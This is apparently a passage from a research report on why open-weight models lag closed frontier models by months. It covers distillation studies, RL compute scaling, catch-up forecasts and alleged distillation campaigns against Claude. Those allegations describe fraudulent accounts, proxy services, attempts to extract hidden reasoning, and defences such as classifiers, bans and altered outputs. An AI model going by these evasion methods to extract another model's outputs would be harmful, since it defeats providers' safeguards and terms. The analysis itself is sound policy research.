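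Training an agent on partial reasoning can be worse than training it on none. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports that a student trained on a teacher's full visible reasoning completed 41.5% of tasks on WebArena, a test of using websites. A student trained on records without reasoning completed 33.6%. Cutting each passage of reasoning off after 250 characters lowered the score to 26.8%, probably because the student learned to stop in the middle of a thought. Giving the teacher a larger thinking budget lowered the student's score to 24.4%. The researchers suspect that this teacher did more of its thinking in hidden reasoning and wrote only a summary.

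*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a test by Anthropic in which student models trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Students trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, so they failed about 44% more often. Without the students' scores before training, we can't tell what share of the benefit was lost by using summaries.

A distiller can also try to replace the missing text. *TraceForge* (2026) describes keeping the teacher's answer and generating a new chain of thought for it in the style of the student's model family. That style may be easier for the student to learn, but the experiments do not separate its effect from that of other differences between the methods.

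### Where distilled models fall short

Smaller student models lose more knowledge than mathematical skill. In DeepSeek's table, going from the 32-billion-parameter model to the 1.5-billion-parameter one lowers the MATH score by a tenth and the GPQA score by almost half, to nine points above guessing. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models are also weak on questions that need a lot of factual recall.

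Long agent tasks are also difficult because a student's small departures from the teacher's behaviour add up. If a student departs from what the teacher would have done in 1% of its steps, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without departing. Once it departs, it may be in a situation that the teacher's records never show. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise recovering from its own mistakes. Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, argues that reasoning across many environments typically needs large-scale training of this kind. A distiller therefore still has to build environments, although the teacher can help write them.

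Evidence that distillation helps with unfamiliar tasks is mixed. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on software tests than on the ARC puzzles. Software skills may be easier to distil, or Chinese developers may have concentrated on skills that customers pay for. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), reports finding that distillation can improve dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the outputs used for training contain little about those subjects. If so, student models gain abilities beyond the tasks they are trained on. But Anthropic has an interest in making distillation look dangerous, and the report gives no scores for this experiment.

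### The allegations and the replies

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. By September, it had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collects several of the later figures. The last column of the table below assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, the figure Epoch AI takes from Lambert.

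| Developer | Period or disclosure | Exchanges, at least | Tokens, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 400,000 | 4 billion |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |
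| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 230 billion |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | 120 billion |

DeepSeek's 800,000 examples from R1 came to only about 4 billion tokens, so most of these campaigns could have supplied far more. But not every exchange became training data. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba also used Claude to build its training software, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models'. Anyone who tested those models through the companies' own services could unknowingly have been scoring Claude. Running the downloaded weights, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, avoids that risk.

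The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory on 8 September, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of making distillation the core of their development, "not merely a supplement". The agencies list Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released the original V3 and R1 before either of those models existed. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after the period they give. They also claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which is possible, though the two models were released only five weeks apart.

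China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reports. Chinese officials had taken a softer line in private talks in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique".

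The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Distillation is not illegal, and American companies routinely distil their own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models, and violating those terms is a breach of contract. Anthropic says the proxy services used stolen credit cards and fake identities, which are harder to defend as standard practice.

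### How much of the present lag it explains

According to AsiaOne, a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and none offered a measurement.

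The Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents shows that the practice is common and openly described. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. They warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

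CNAS argues that such large campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they were not worthwhile. That is a fair argument that they bring some benefit, but it gives little indication of how much. CNAS acknowledges that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Epoch AI still made a rough estimate, from evidence it calls patchy. It guessed that for developers with a tenth of the frontier companies' compute, distillation narrows the compute gap "several times" without closing it. Judging by the small models distilled from R1 alone, the saving in pre-training compute would be several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH, but such narrow tests overstate the benefits of distillation. For a broader view, Epoch AI looked at OpenAI's mini models, which probably have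 several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI also used Ai2's Olmo 3, trained on a sixth of the tokens of comparable models, as an upper limit on the saving from distillation, because distillation was only one part of Ai2's method.

R1 is a poor example for the American case because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning and R1-Zero learned to reason without examples. The OpenAI answers in V3's training text may still have helped somewhat. The case is stronger for the agent models of 2026, given the volumes in the table and the shortage of training environments.

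Chinese developers also learn from one another. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, published in aiproem, reports that people around the Chinese laboratories attribute the short lag to DeepSeek's open releases, which give everyone else a near-frontier base model to train further. These releases would help even a company that had never queried Claude, although some of what it inherited might have come originally from American models.

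Anthropic tightened its defences against distillation in the autumn of 2026, which may provide better evidence. If distillation is the main reason for the short lag and other closed developers tighten their defences too, open-weight models trained from scratch after that should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro is too early to test this, because it was released in October and built on a model from July.

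### Following a leader and passing it

A lab that distills a stronger model has to wait for that model's release, collect its outputs and train on them. Epoch AI estimates that a new training run takes perhaps three months, during which the leading lab keeps improving its models. Distilling labs can shorten the delay by switching to a newer model partway through a run. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

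A student model can surpass the teacher it copies. Suppose a teacher solves a problem in 30% of its attempts. A developer with a verifier can keep only the successes, and a student trained on them might solve the problem more often than the teacher does. The student can also learn from several teachers with different strengths, or use a teacher as a grader, which helps when judging an answer is easier than producing one. The developer can then run its own reinforcement learning from a higher starting point, using compute it would otherwise have needed to catch up.

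There are signs that distilled models can beat their teachers on particular tasks. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that covertly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's cyber abilities. Kimi K3 is a stronger example if the American agencies are right that it was distilled from Claude Fable 5. It beat that model in Arena's front-end coding ranking and on the agent tests that SemiAnalysis chose.

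No open-weight model has yet turned such wins into an overall lead. Epoch AI thinks a developer with less compute can overtake the leaders only by developing better methods than theirs, and that distillation mainly helps it get close enough to try. DeepSeek took much the same view in its R1 paper, calling distillation economical but expecting further advances to need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

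### Defences and what they cost

许 reports that Anthropic's defences now have three layers. The company restricts access to Claude's reasoning, for instance by preventing new accounts from editing the record of a conversation. Classifiers block attempts to extract the reasoning, and Anthropic tightens limits on accounts that keep trying and charges them for the blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

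Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that these measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Even with a 99% cut, Alibaba's campaign would have produced about 15 billion tokens in three months, nearly four times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Such a cut would matter more to a developer that wanted broad agent skills than to one that wanted a thousand good examples of mathematical reasoning.

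Defenses against distillation also burden honest customers. Some developers had to rewrite their software. The classifiers wrongly block up to one request in a thousand, and customers may still have to pay for those requests. Anthropic says it also gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of requests from distillers.

Another approach is to let distillers have the text but make it less useful. The US agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes disrupting "thought anchors", the sentences that most influence the rest of a chain of thought. In a first test, after a student model was trained on a teacher's reasoning, the two concentrated on more of the same sentences, which suggests that disrupting those sentences could make distillation less effective. But a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would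 get worse responses without knowing why.

The surest defence against distillation is not to sell the model. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public could not use, but restricting access also meant that most customers could not buy them.

One company's defences also do little because distillers can switch to a rival's model with weaker protection, or reach the same model through a cloud provider. CNAS notes that Amazon's cloud service promises not to share users' inputs and outputs with the companies whose models it hosts. That promise protects hospitals and banks, but it also keeps Anthropic from seeing much of what a distiller does there.

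## How much training compute catching up takes

Distillation can shorten the work, but an open-weight developer still has to pre-train a base model, run reinforcement learning on it and do the experiments that both steps require. R1's reinforcement learning took surprisingly little compute, but OpenAI and others have since increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning about tenfold from one generation to the next.

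### What R1 and o3 used

Epoch AI's early estimate for R1, 6 × 10²³ operations, assumes that the model wrote about two trillion tokens during reinforcement learning. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so the total is 8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²³. Epoch AI put the cost at about $1 million, a fifth of what V3's pre-training cost.

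DeepSeek's own figures, in the longer version of *DeepSeek-R1*, are much lower:

| Stage | GPU-hours (Nvidia H800) | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

V3's pre-training took about 2.66 million GPU-hours, or $5.3 million at the same price per GPU-hour, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. The reasoning stages therefore added about 5.5% to that cost, not 20%.

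The number of operations must also have been lower than Epoch AI thought. V3's pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed, the 142,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning would have taken 1.6 × 10²³, about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate, and reinforcement learning usually uses chips less efficiently. The estimate of two trillion tokens also looks too high. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would have needed to average nearly 400,000 tokens each to reach it, while DeepSeek limited R1's attempts to 32,768. Epoch AI made its estimate before DeepSeek published these details and warned that it was very uncertain.

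Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, almost as many as R1 took on similar chips. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed less than a thousandth as many operations. But both companies first trained their models on other models' reasoning, so these figures are a poor guide to how much compute a leading developer needs.

OpenAI has never published absolute figures for o1's or o3's training compute. Its o3 announcement included a graph of AIME scores against training compute, in which o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Epoch AI thinks the graph counts only reasoning training, because it shows an early version of o1 scoring about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If o1's reasoning training used as much compute as R1's, which is only a guess, o3's reinforcement learning would have cost about $3 million at DeepSeek's prices. That is less than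 V3's pre-training cost, and DeepSeek could easily afford it. But o1 was probably larger than R1, which would make the real figure higher.

More pre-training did not make OpenAI's GPT-4.5 more capable than o3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, after pre-training, GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3. However, GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, below o3's 149.

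Compute for reasoning training cannot keep growing tenfold every four months for long. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. At tenfold growth every four months, compute would rise from 1.6 × 10²³ operations to 10²⁶, roughly the size of the largest training runs at the time, in about eleven months. After that, Epoch AI expected reasoning training to grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year. DeepSeek caught up with o1 while reasoning training was still cheap, and later followers have not had that advantage.

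### Why generating attempts takes most of the chips

A typical experiment in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) ran on 80 chips. Of these, 64 only generated rollouts and the other 16 updated the model, even though generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it.

This is because a model generating text has to finish one token before it can start the next. At each step, the chips read the model's weights from memory and spend much of their time waiting for them. During training, the whole text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel. If both groups of chips handle the same tokens, each training chip performs about 12 times as many operations as each generating chip.

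This division of labour helps developers that lack the newest chips. Generation depends heavily on memory speed, and separate machines can work on separate attempts, as Prime Intellect's worldwide training run showed. The advantage shrinks for a model the size of Kimi K3, which needs many closely linked chips to generate one answer.

### The shape of the curve and its ceiling

To find out what more reinforcement learning buys, Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times R1's total and on newer chips. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, keeping back 1,000 for testing. The share of correct attempts, R, rose with training compute C along an S-curve:

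R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the longest run, B was 1.7 and A was 0.645. With those values, the model makes 87% of its possible gain at three times C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid. Another tenfold increase would add less than 2% of the possible gain.

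That run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half well. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the model was levelling off near 65%.

Several changes raised the ceiling:

- Calculating the model's last layer with higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. This reduces the same rounding mismatch between generation and training that caused trouble for Tang and colleagues.
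- GRPO and ByteDance's variant ignore a token once its probability has moved too far in one update. Two newer formulas avoid this loss of information in different ways, and both reached a clearly higher ceiling.
- Longer attempts and larger batches slowed early progress but led to better final results.
- A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's score with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute.

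Other popular adjustments mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. The improvements also overlap. When Khatri and colleagues removed them one at a time from their finished recipe, the ceiling usually stayed about the same, and training mainly became less efficient.

The best method in a small test may be the wrong one for a large run, which is a problem for developers with little compute. Small batches, for example, looked better at first but were later overtaken by larger ones. Developers can detect this by extrapolating the curves from trial runs, but only if those runs are long enough.

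Later work suggests the ceiling is harder to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits as well as the S-curve in the range where most developers work, because the plateau appears only very late in training. In mathematics, predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. The two results are compatible because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, but a developer whose runs end there can't tell how far away the ceiling is.

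### Turning a shortage of compute into months

A simple model gives a rough idea of how long a shortage of compute delays a follower. It is an illustration, and its assumptions matter as much as its results. Suppose a leader reaches a certain score with C operations. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls about sixfold a year. After t months, the same score then takes C × 6^(−t/12) operations. A follower that can afford C / k operations reaches the score after

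t = 12 × ln k / ln 6 months.

With half the leader's compute, the follower waits 4.6 months, and each further halving adds another 4.6. A lag of six to nine months corresponds to a k of about 2.4 to 3.8, while a follower with a tenth of the compute waits about 15 months. The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress:

| Fall in compute needed per year | Lag if k = 3 | Lag if k = 10 | k for a lag of 6–9 months |
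|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 25 months | 1.7–2.3 |
| 6-fold | 7 months | 15 months | 2.4–3.8 |
| 16-fold | 5 months | 10 months | 4–8 |
| 60-fold | 3 months | 7 months | 8–22 |

The threefold rate comes from an older study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. A LessWrong reader objected that the result depends largely on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Both used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient training, so later models could easily match them with far less. A follower can benefit from a leader's inefficient training, but it shouldn't expect such savings when the leader trains efficiently.

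The model's most important assumption is that the follower learns every new method immediately. Any delay adds directly to the lag. Even a follower that understood a new method on release day would need about three months for a training run, by Epoch AI's estimate. That would increase a 15-month lag to 18 months, and a total lag of six to nine months would then require a k of only 1.6 to 2.4.

The model also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a design that saves 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations and 75% at 10²⁵. A follower with smaller runs would gain less from copying it.

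Some of the progress is also hard to copy because it comes from better data, which papers on new methods seldom supply. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these savings come to less than twofold a year. Most of the sixfold rate must therefore come from things outside this experiment, such as reinforcement learning, methods that help only in large runs, or private data.

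The model is too pessimistic, though, in assuming that the follower's compute stays fixed, because in practice budgets grow. If the follower's compute grows fourfold a year, the formula becomes t = 12 × ln k / (ln 6 + ln 4), and a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the fixed score in 8.7 months instead of 15. A lag of six to nine months then corresponds to a k of about 5 to 11.

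The model's predicted lag can be far off in a single case, as it was for R1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, including pre-training, and, much more speculatively, that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. The model predicts a lag of 9 to 15 months for that tenfold difference, but R1 matched o1-preview in a little over four months. Reinforcement learning brought an unusually large gain in efficiency, and DeepSeek obtained it within months.

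### What Anthropic's figures change

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits rapid algorithmic progress. Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The disclosure covers most of the models but not all, and Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks the largest, Fable and Mythos, may well have used more.

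Even 10²⁶ operations is about 33 times the compute of V3's pre-training. Kimi K3 probably used well under 10²⁶ too. It uses an estimated 50 billion parameters per token, so it would have needed more than 300 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach that level, over 20 times as many as V3.

The disclosure means that the leaders' advantage in training compute is smaller than many outsiders thought. Nesov, for example, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Claude Opus 4 models. If the true figure is below 10²⁶, a follower's shortage of compute is less than a third as large, and the lag predicted by the model with fixed budgets is more than seven months shorter. The measured lags have not changed, so something else must account for more of them, most likely methods and data that Anthropic has and its followers lack.

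IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also believes his company trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he has no access to their data. Model sizes offer weak evidence for this. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) infers from a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, roughly half as many as Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot needed a much larger model to compete with it.

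Other figures from Kaplan, reported by Radar Digital, are more encouraging for open-weight developers. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A developer can therefore gain a lot from further training without a better base model.

### Chips, export controls and experiments

If methods matter this much, the compute used to find them may matter more than the compute used for the final training run. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Even MiniMax and Z.ai, which can learn from what the leaders release, use more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

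The leaders can run many more experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company's spending is growing about fourfold a year and has since reached nearly $10 billion a quarter. At that level, Anthropic spends as much every four minutes or so as R1's entire reasoning training cost, although much of the money goes on serving customers.

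More chips help some kinds of research more than others. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes the total operations an innovation needs from the number of chips that must work at once. For instance, a new way of dividing a model among chips may take little computation to test but require a large cluster. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that hardware restrictions are unlikely to stop improvements that already work in small models, but may do much more to slow those that help only at large scale.

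This fits what American export controls appear to have done so far. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 on 512 H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under earlier export rules. The two runs took less than 12 days in total and used a quarter as many chips as V3's pre-training. Controls that leave a company with a few thousand chips can't prevent runs of that size, but they can limit how many it tries and how large its next base model is.

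Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent them abroad through cloud services, and China is trying to make more of its own. But Epoch AI thinks the gap in ability is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand quickly. The gap could also grow, since American companies are building data centres with millions of chips each. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said it may already be widening. In the model, doubling a follower's shortage of compute adds 4.6 months to the lag if the follower's budget is fixed, or 2.6 months if it grows fourfold a year. Neither figure includes the time the follower loses by running fewer experiments.

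Better access to chips would not be enough to remove the lag. Amazon faces no export controls and runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, yet its open-weight Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier at release, compared with 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon has many other uses for its chips, and Ergo may have received only a small share. The lag therefore also depends on how much compute companies choose to spend on models they give away.

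## Forecasts of catching up and how they turned out

Since late 2024, researchers, journalists and traders on forecasting sites have predicted when open-weight models would catch up, and several of their deadlines have passed. The release dates of earlier models give a baseline for judging these predictions.

### How long it took to match earlier models

The table shows the time from a closed model's public release to the publication of the first open-weight model that scored at least as high. Most rows use Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. These rows compare best estimates, so an open-weight model that scored even slightly lower doesn't count as having caught up.

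| Closed model | Released | First open-weight match | Measure | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | SemiAnalysis, four tests | 17 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 | ECI | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 | ECI | 2.3 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | ECI | 4.3 |
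| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 25 July 2025 | ECI | 7.2 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | ECI | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | ECI | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | ECI | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | ECI | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | ECI | 5.7 |
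| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | Progress Index | 4.9 |

The GPT-3.5 Turbo figure depends heavily on which tests are used. On the four that SemiAnalysis chose, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, and no open-weight model closed the gap until Llama 3.1 405B. On the ECI, Llama 2 was slightly ahead of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, released five weeks before Llama 2.

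Open-weight models did not clearly take longer to match reasoning models than to match the ordinary language models before them. The seven reasoning models with ECI scores took 7.2 months to match on average. Among the earlier models, GPT-4 took 16 months and GPT-4o took two, and DeepSeek V3 passed the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet after about six. There are too few models, with too wide a spread, to show a difference in either direction. The seven reasoning-model matches also aren't independent, since Kimi K3 accounts for three of them.

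However, keeping the delay at seven months became harder. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A seven-month delay therefore went from a gap of 3.5 points to one of about 8, and open-weight developers had to improve more than twice as fast to keep the delay from growing.

Most of these times are longer than the lags of two to five months that testers often report at release. Kimi K3 shows why both figures can be right. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first closed model to reach Kimi K3's ECI score, 4.7 months before Moonshot published the weights. Kimi K3 was also the first open-weight model to pass Gemini 3 Pro, which was over eight months old by then. The wait for open-weight models to match one particular closed model is therefore likely to be longer than the usual lag.

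The halving in catch-up time that SemiAnalysis found from one era to the next depends on its choice of tests. The firm says open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, with R1's May 2025 update, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, with Kimi K2.6. On the ECI, the two times were almost the same, at 4.3 and 4.4 months. The halving also depends on which model starts the latest era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's tests and took six months to match, so starting with GPT-5.2 would make the latest drop about 30% instead of about half.

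### When outsiders matched o3

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, 7.5 months after announcing o3 and 3.6 months after releasing it. The model scored 140.7 on the ECI, well below o3's 147.1 and also below o1's 142.7, although State of AI described its reasoning as close to o4-mini's. Because OpenAI made both models, a match would have shown what the company was willing to release openly, but very little about whether anyone else could build a model as capable as o3.

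The first outside model to match o3 depends on the rule:

| What counts as a match | First outside model | After o3's release | After its announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statistical near-tie on the ECI | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 3.3 months | 7.1 months |
| A higher best estimate on the ECI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 months | 13.2 months |
| The preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 | Kimi K3 at the latest, July 2026 | – | 19 months |

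Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 2.3 points lower than o3. By a rough calculation, which assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent and roughly normal, it would score higher than o3 about one time in ten. That is enough to count as a near-tie under the 5% rule that Epoch AI uses for its lag estimates.

The six-to-nine-month hypothesis holds if near-ties count and time is measured from the announcement. When best estimates are compared and time is measured from the release date, Kimi K2.5 missed the nine-month limit by 11 days. The ARC result took more than twice the nine-month limit, but it is the only row about the expensive preview, which OpenAI never sold.

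Closed developers were not much faster. On best estimates, Google first passed o3 with Gemini 3 Pro, 7.1 months after o3's release, and Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. Moonshot took only about two months longer. xAI had come within 0.2 points of o3 with Grok 4 in July 2025, so counting near-ties would shorten the closed companies' times as well. But most of the nine months seems to reflect how strong o3 was, and only a smaller part any special difficulty for open-weight developers.

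DeepSeek itself was slower, and its next release did not close the gap as The Decoder had suggested it might. No DeepSeek model passed o3 on the ECI until V4 Pro in April 2026, 15 months after R1.

### Forecasts from 2024 and 2025

When OpenAI announced o3, past delays suggested that open-weight models would take a long time to catch up. TIME had reported a month earlier that Epoch AI put open models about a year behind closed ones. Carlini's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* (2024), a forecasting question about the delay in 2027, assumed that the delay had been fairly steady at 24 months since GPT-2. Its latest example was GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, which came out only 16 months apart. That gap is close to 24 months only if measured from when OpenAI finished training GPT-4.

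Both estimates of the delay were far too long for the first reasoning models. With a one-year delay, an open model would have matched o1-preview in September 2025, eight months after R1 was released. The 2027 question is still open, but no closed model in the table since GPT-4 has taken as long as ten months to match.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, did better with shorter deadlines. One trader bet Yes at 50% on *By the end of Q1 2025*, a question about whether an open model would beat o1 by then. A similar question with a later deadline, *By the end of Q3 2025*, stood at 76%, though only three people had traded. R1 beat o1-preview in January 2025, so both events happened in time.

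The first question was still ambiguous because its title refers to o1 but its conditions refer to o1-preview. On the ECI, R1 scored four points above o1-preview and three below o1, so a reader who went by the title and overall ability would have answered No. The conditions also required a win on only two major benchmarks, which is easier than matching a model overall.

*Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), a question on Metaculus, another forecasting site, covered several years. Metaculus resolved it as No for 2024 and Yes for 2025, and annulled it for 2026. On 1 January 2025, the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V3, was almost ten ECI points behind o1, so a Yes for that date is correct only if "frontier" includes models that score below the best one.

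Other questions mixed ability with events that had little to do with it:

- *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score* set an exact target, 25.2% on FrontierMath before 2026, and allowed any amount of compute, but required Epoch AI to verify the score. One trader, who bought Yes at 46%, thought a capable Chinese model would very probably exist and that the main doubt was how its developer would deal with Epoch AI.
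- Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an open-source model that ranks in the top 35* (2025) combined a release date with a ranking on Arena, where people vote on models' answers. The 21 forecasters gave it 16% in July 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss 18 days after the question opened, so forecasters who had mainly doubted the timing were wrong, whatever they thought of the model.

Epoch AI's measurements can also serve as forecasts. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. This held for o1-preview, which the small gpt-oss-20b passed on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) after 11 months. But among the small models with ECI scores, the first to pass o1 was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which took 14 months, and a newer one of the same size was still two points short of o3 a year after o3's release. Epoch AI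 has not scored every small model, so an unscored one may have matched o1 or o3 earlier.

Nathan Lambert's goal is a fully open "American DeepSeek" by July 2027. Writing on Interconnects in July 2025, he estimated that it would take $100–500 million over two years and gave it a "diminishing, minute probability" given the trends at the time. He first described a model with the scale and performance of the current frontier, but later said he meant the scale of DeepSeek V3 and R1. A fully open model of that size would meet the second description even if it fell well short of the first.

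### What analysts made of Kimi K3

Open-weight models took between 7.5 and 8.2 months to match GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, which fits Lambert's February 2026 forecast of a steady six-to-nine-month lag. The forecast was therefore right, at least until the summer, about how long a leading closed model goes unmatched. It was too pessimistic about how far behind the frontier a new open-weight model is at launch, since Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro were two to three months behind by Raschka's count.

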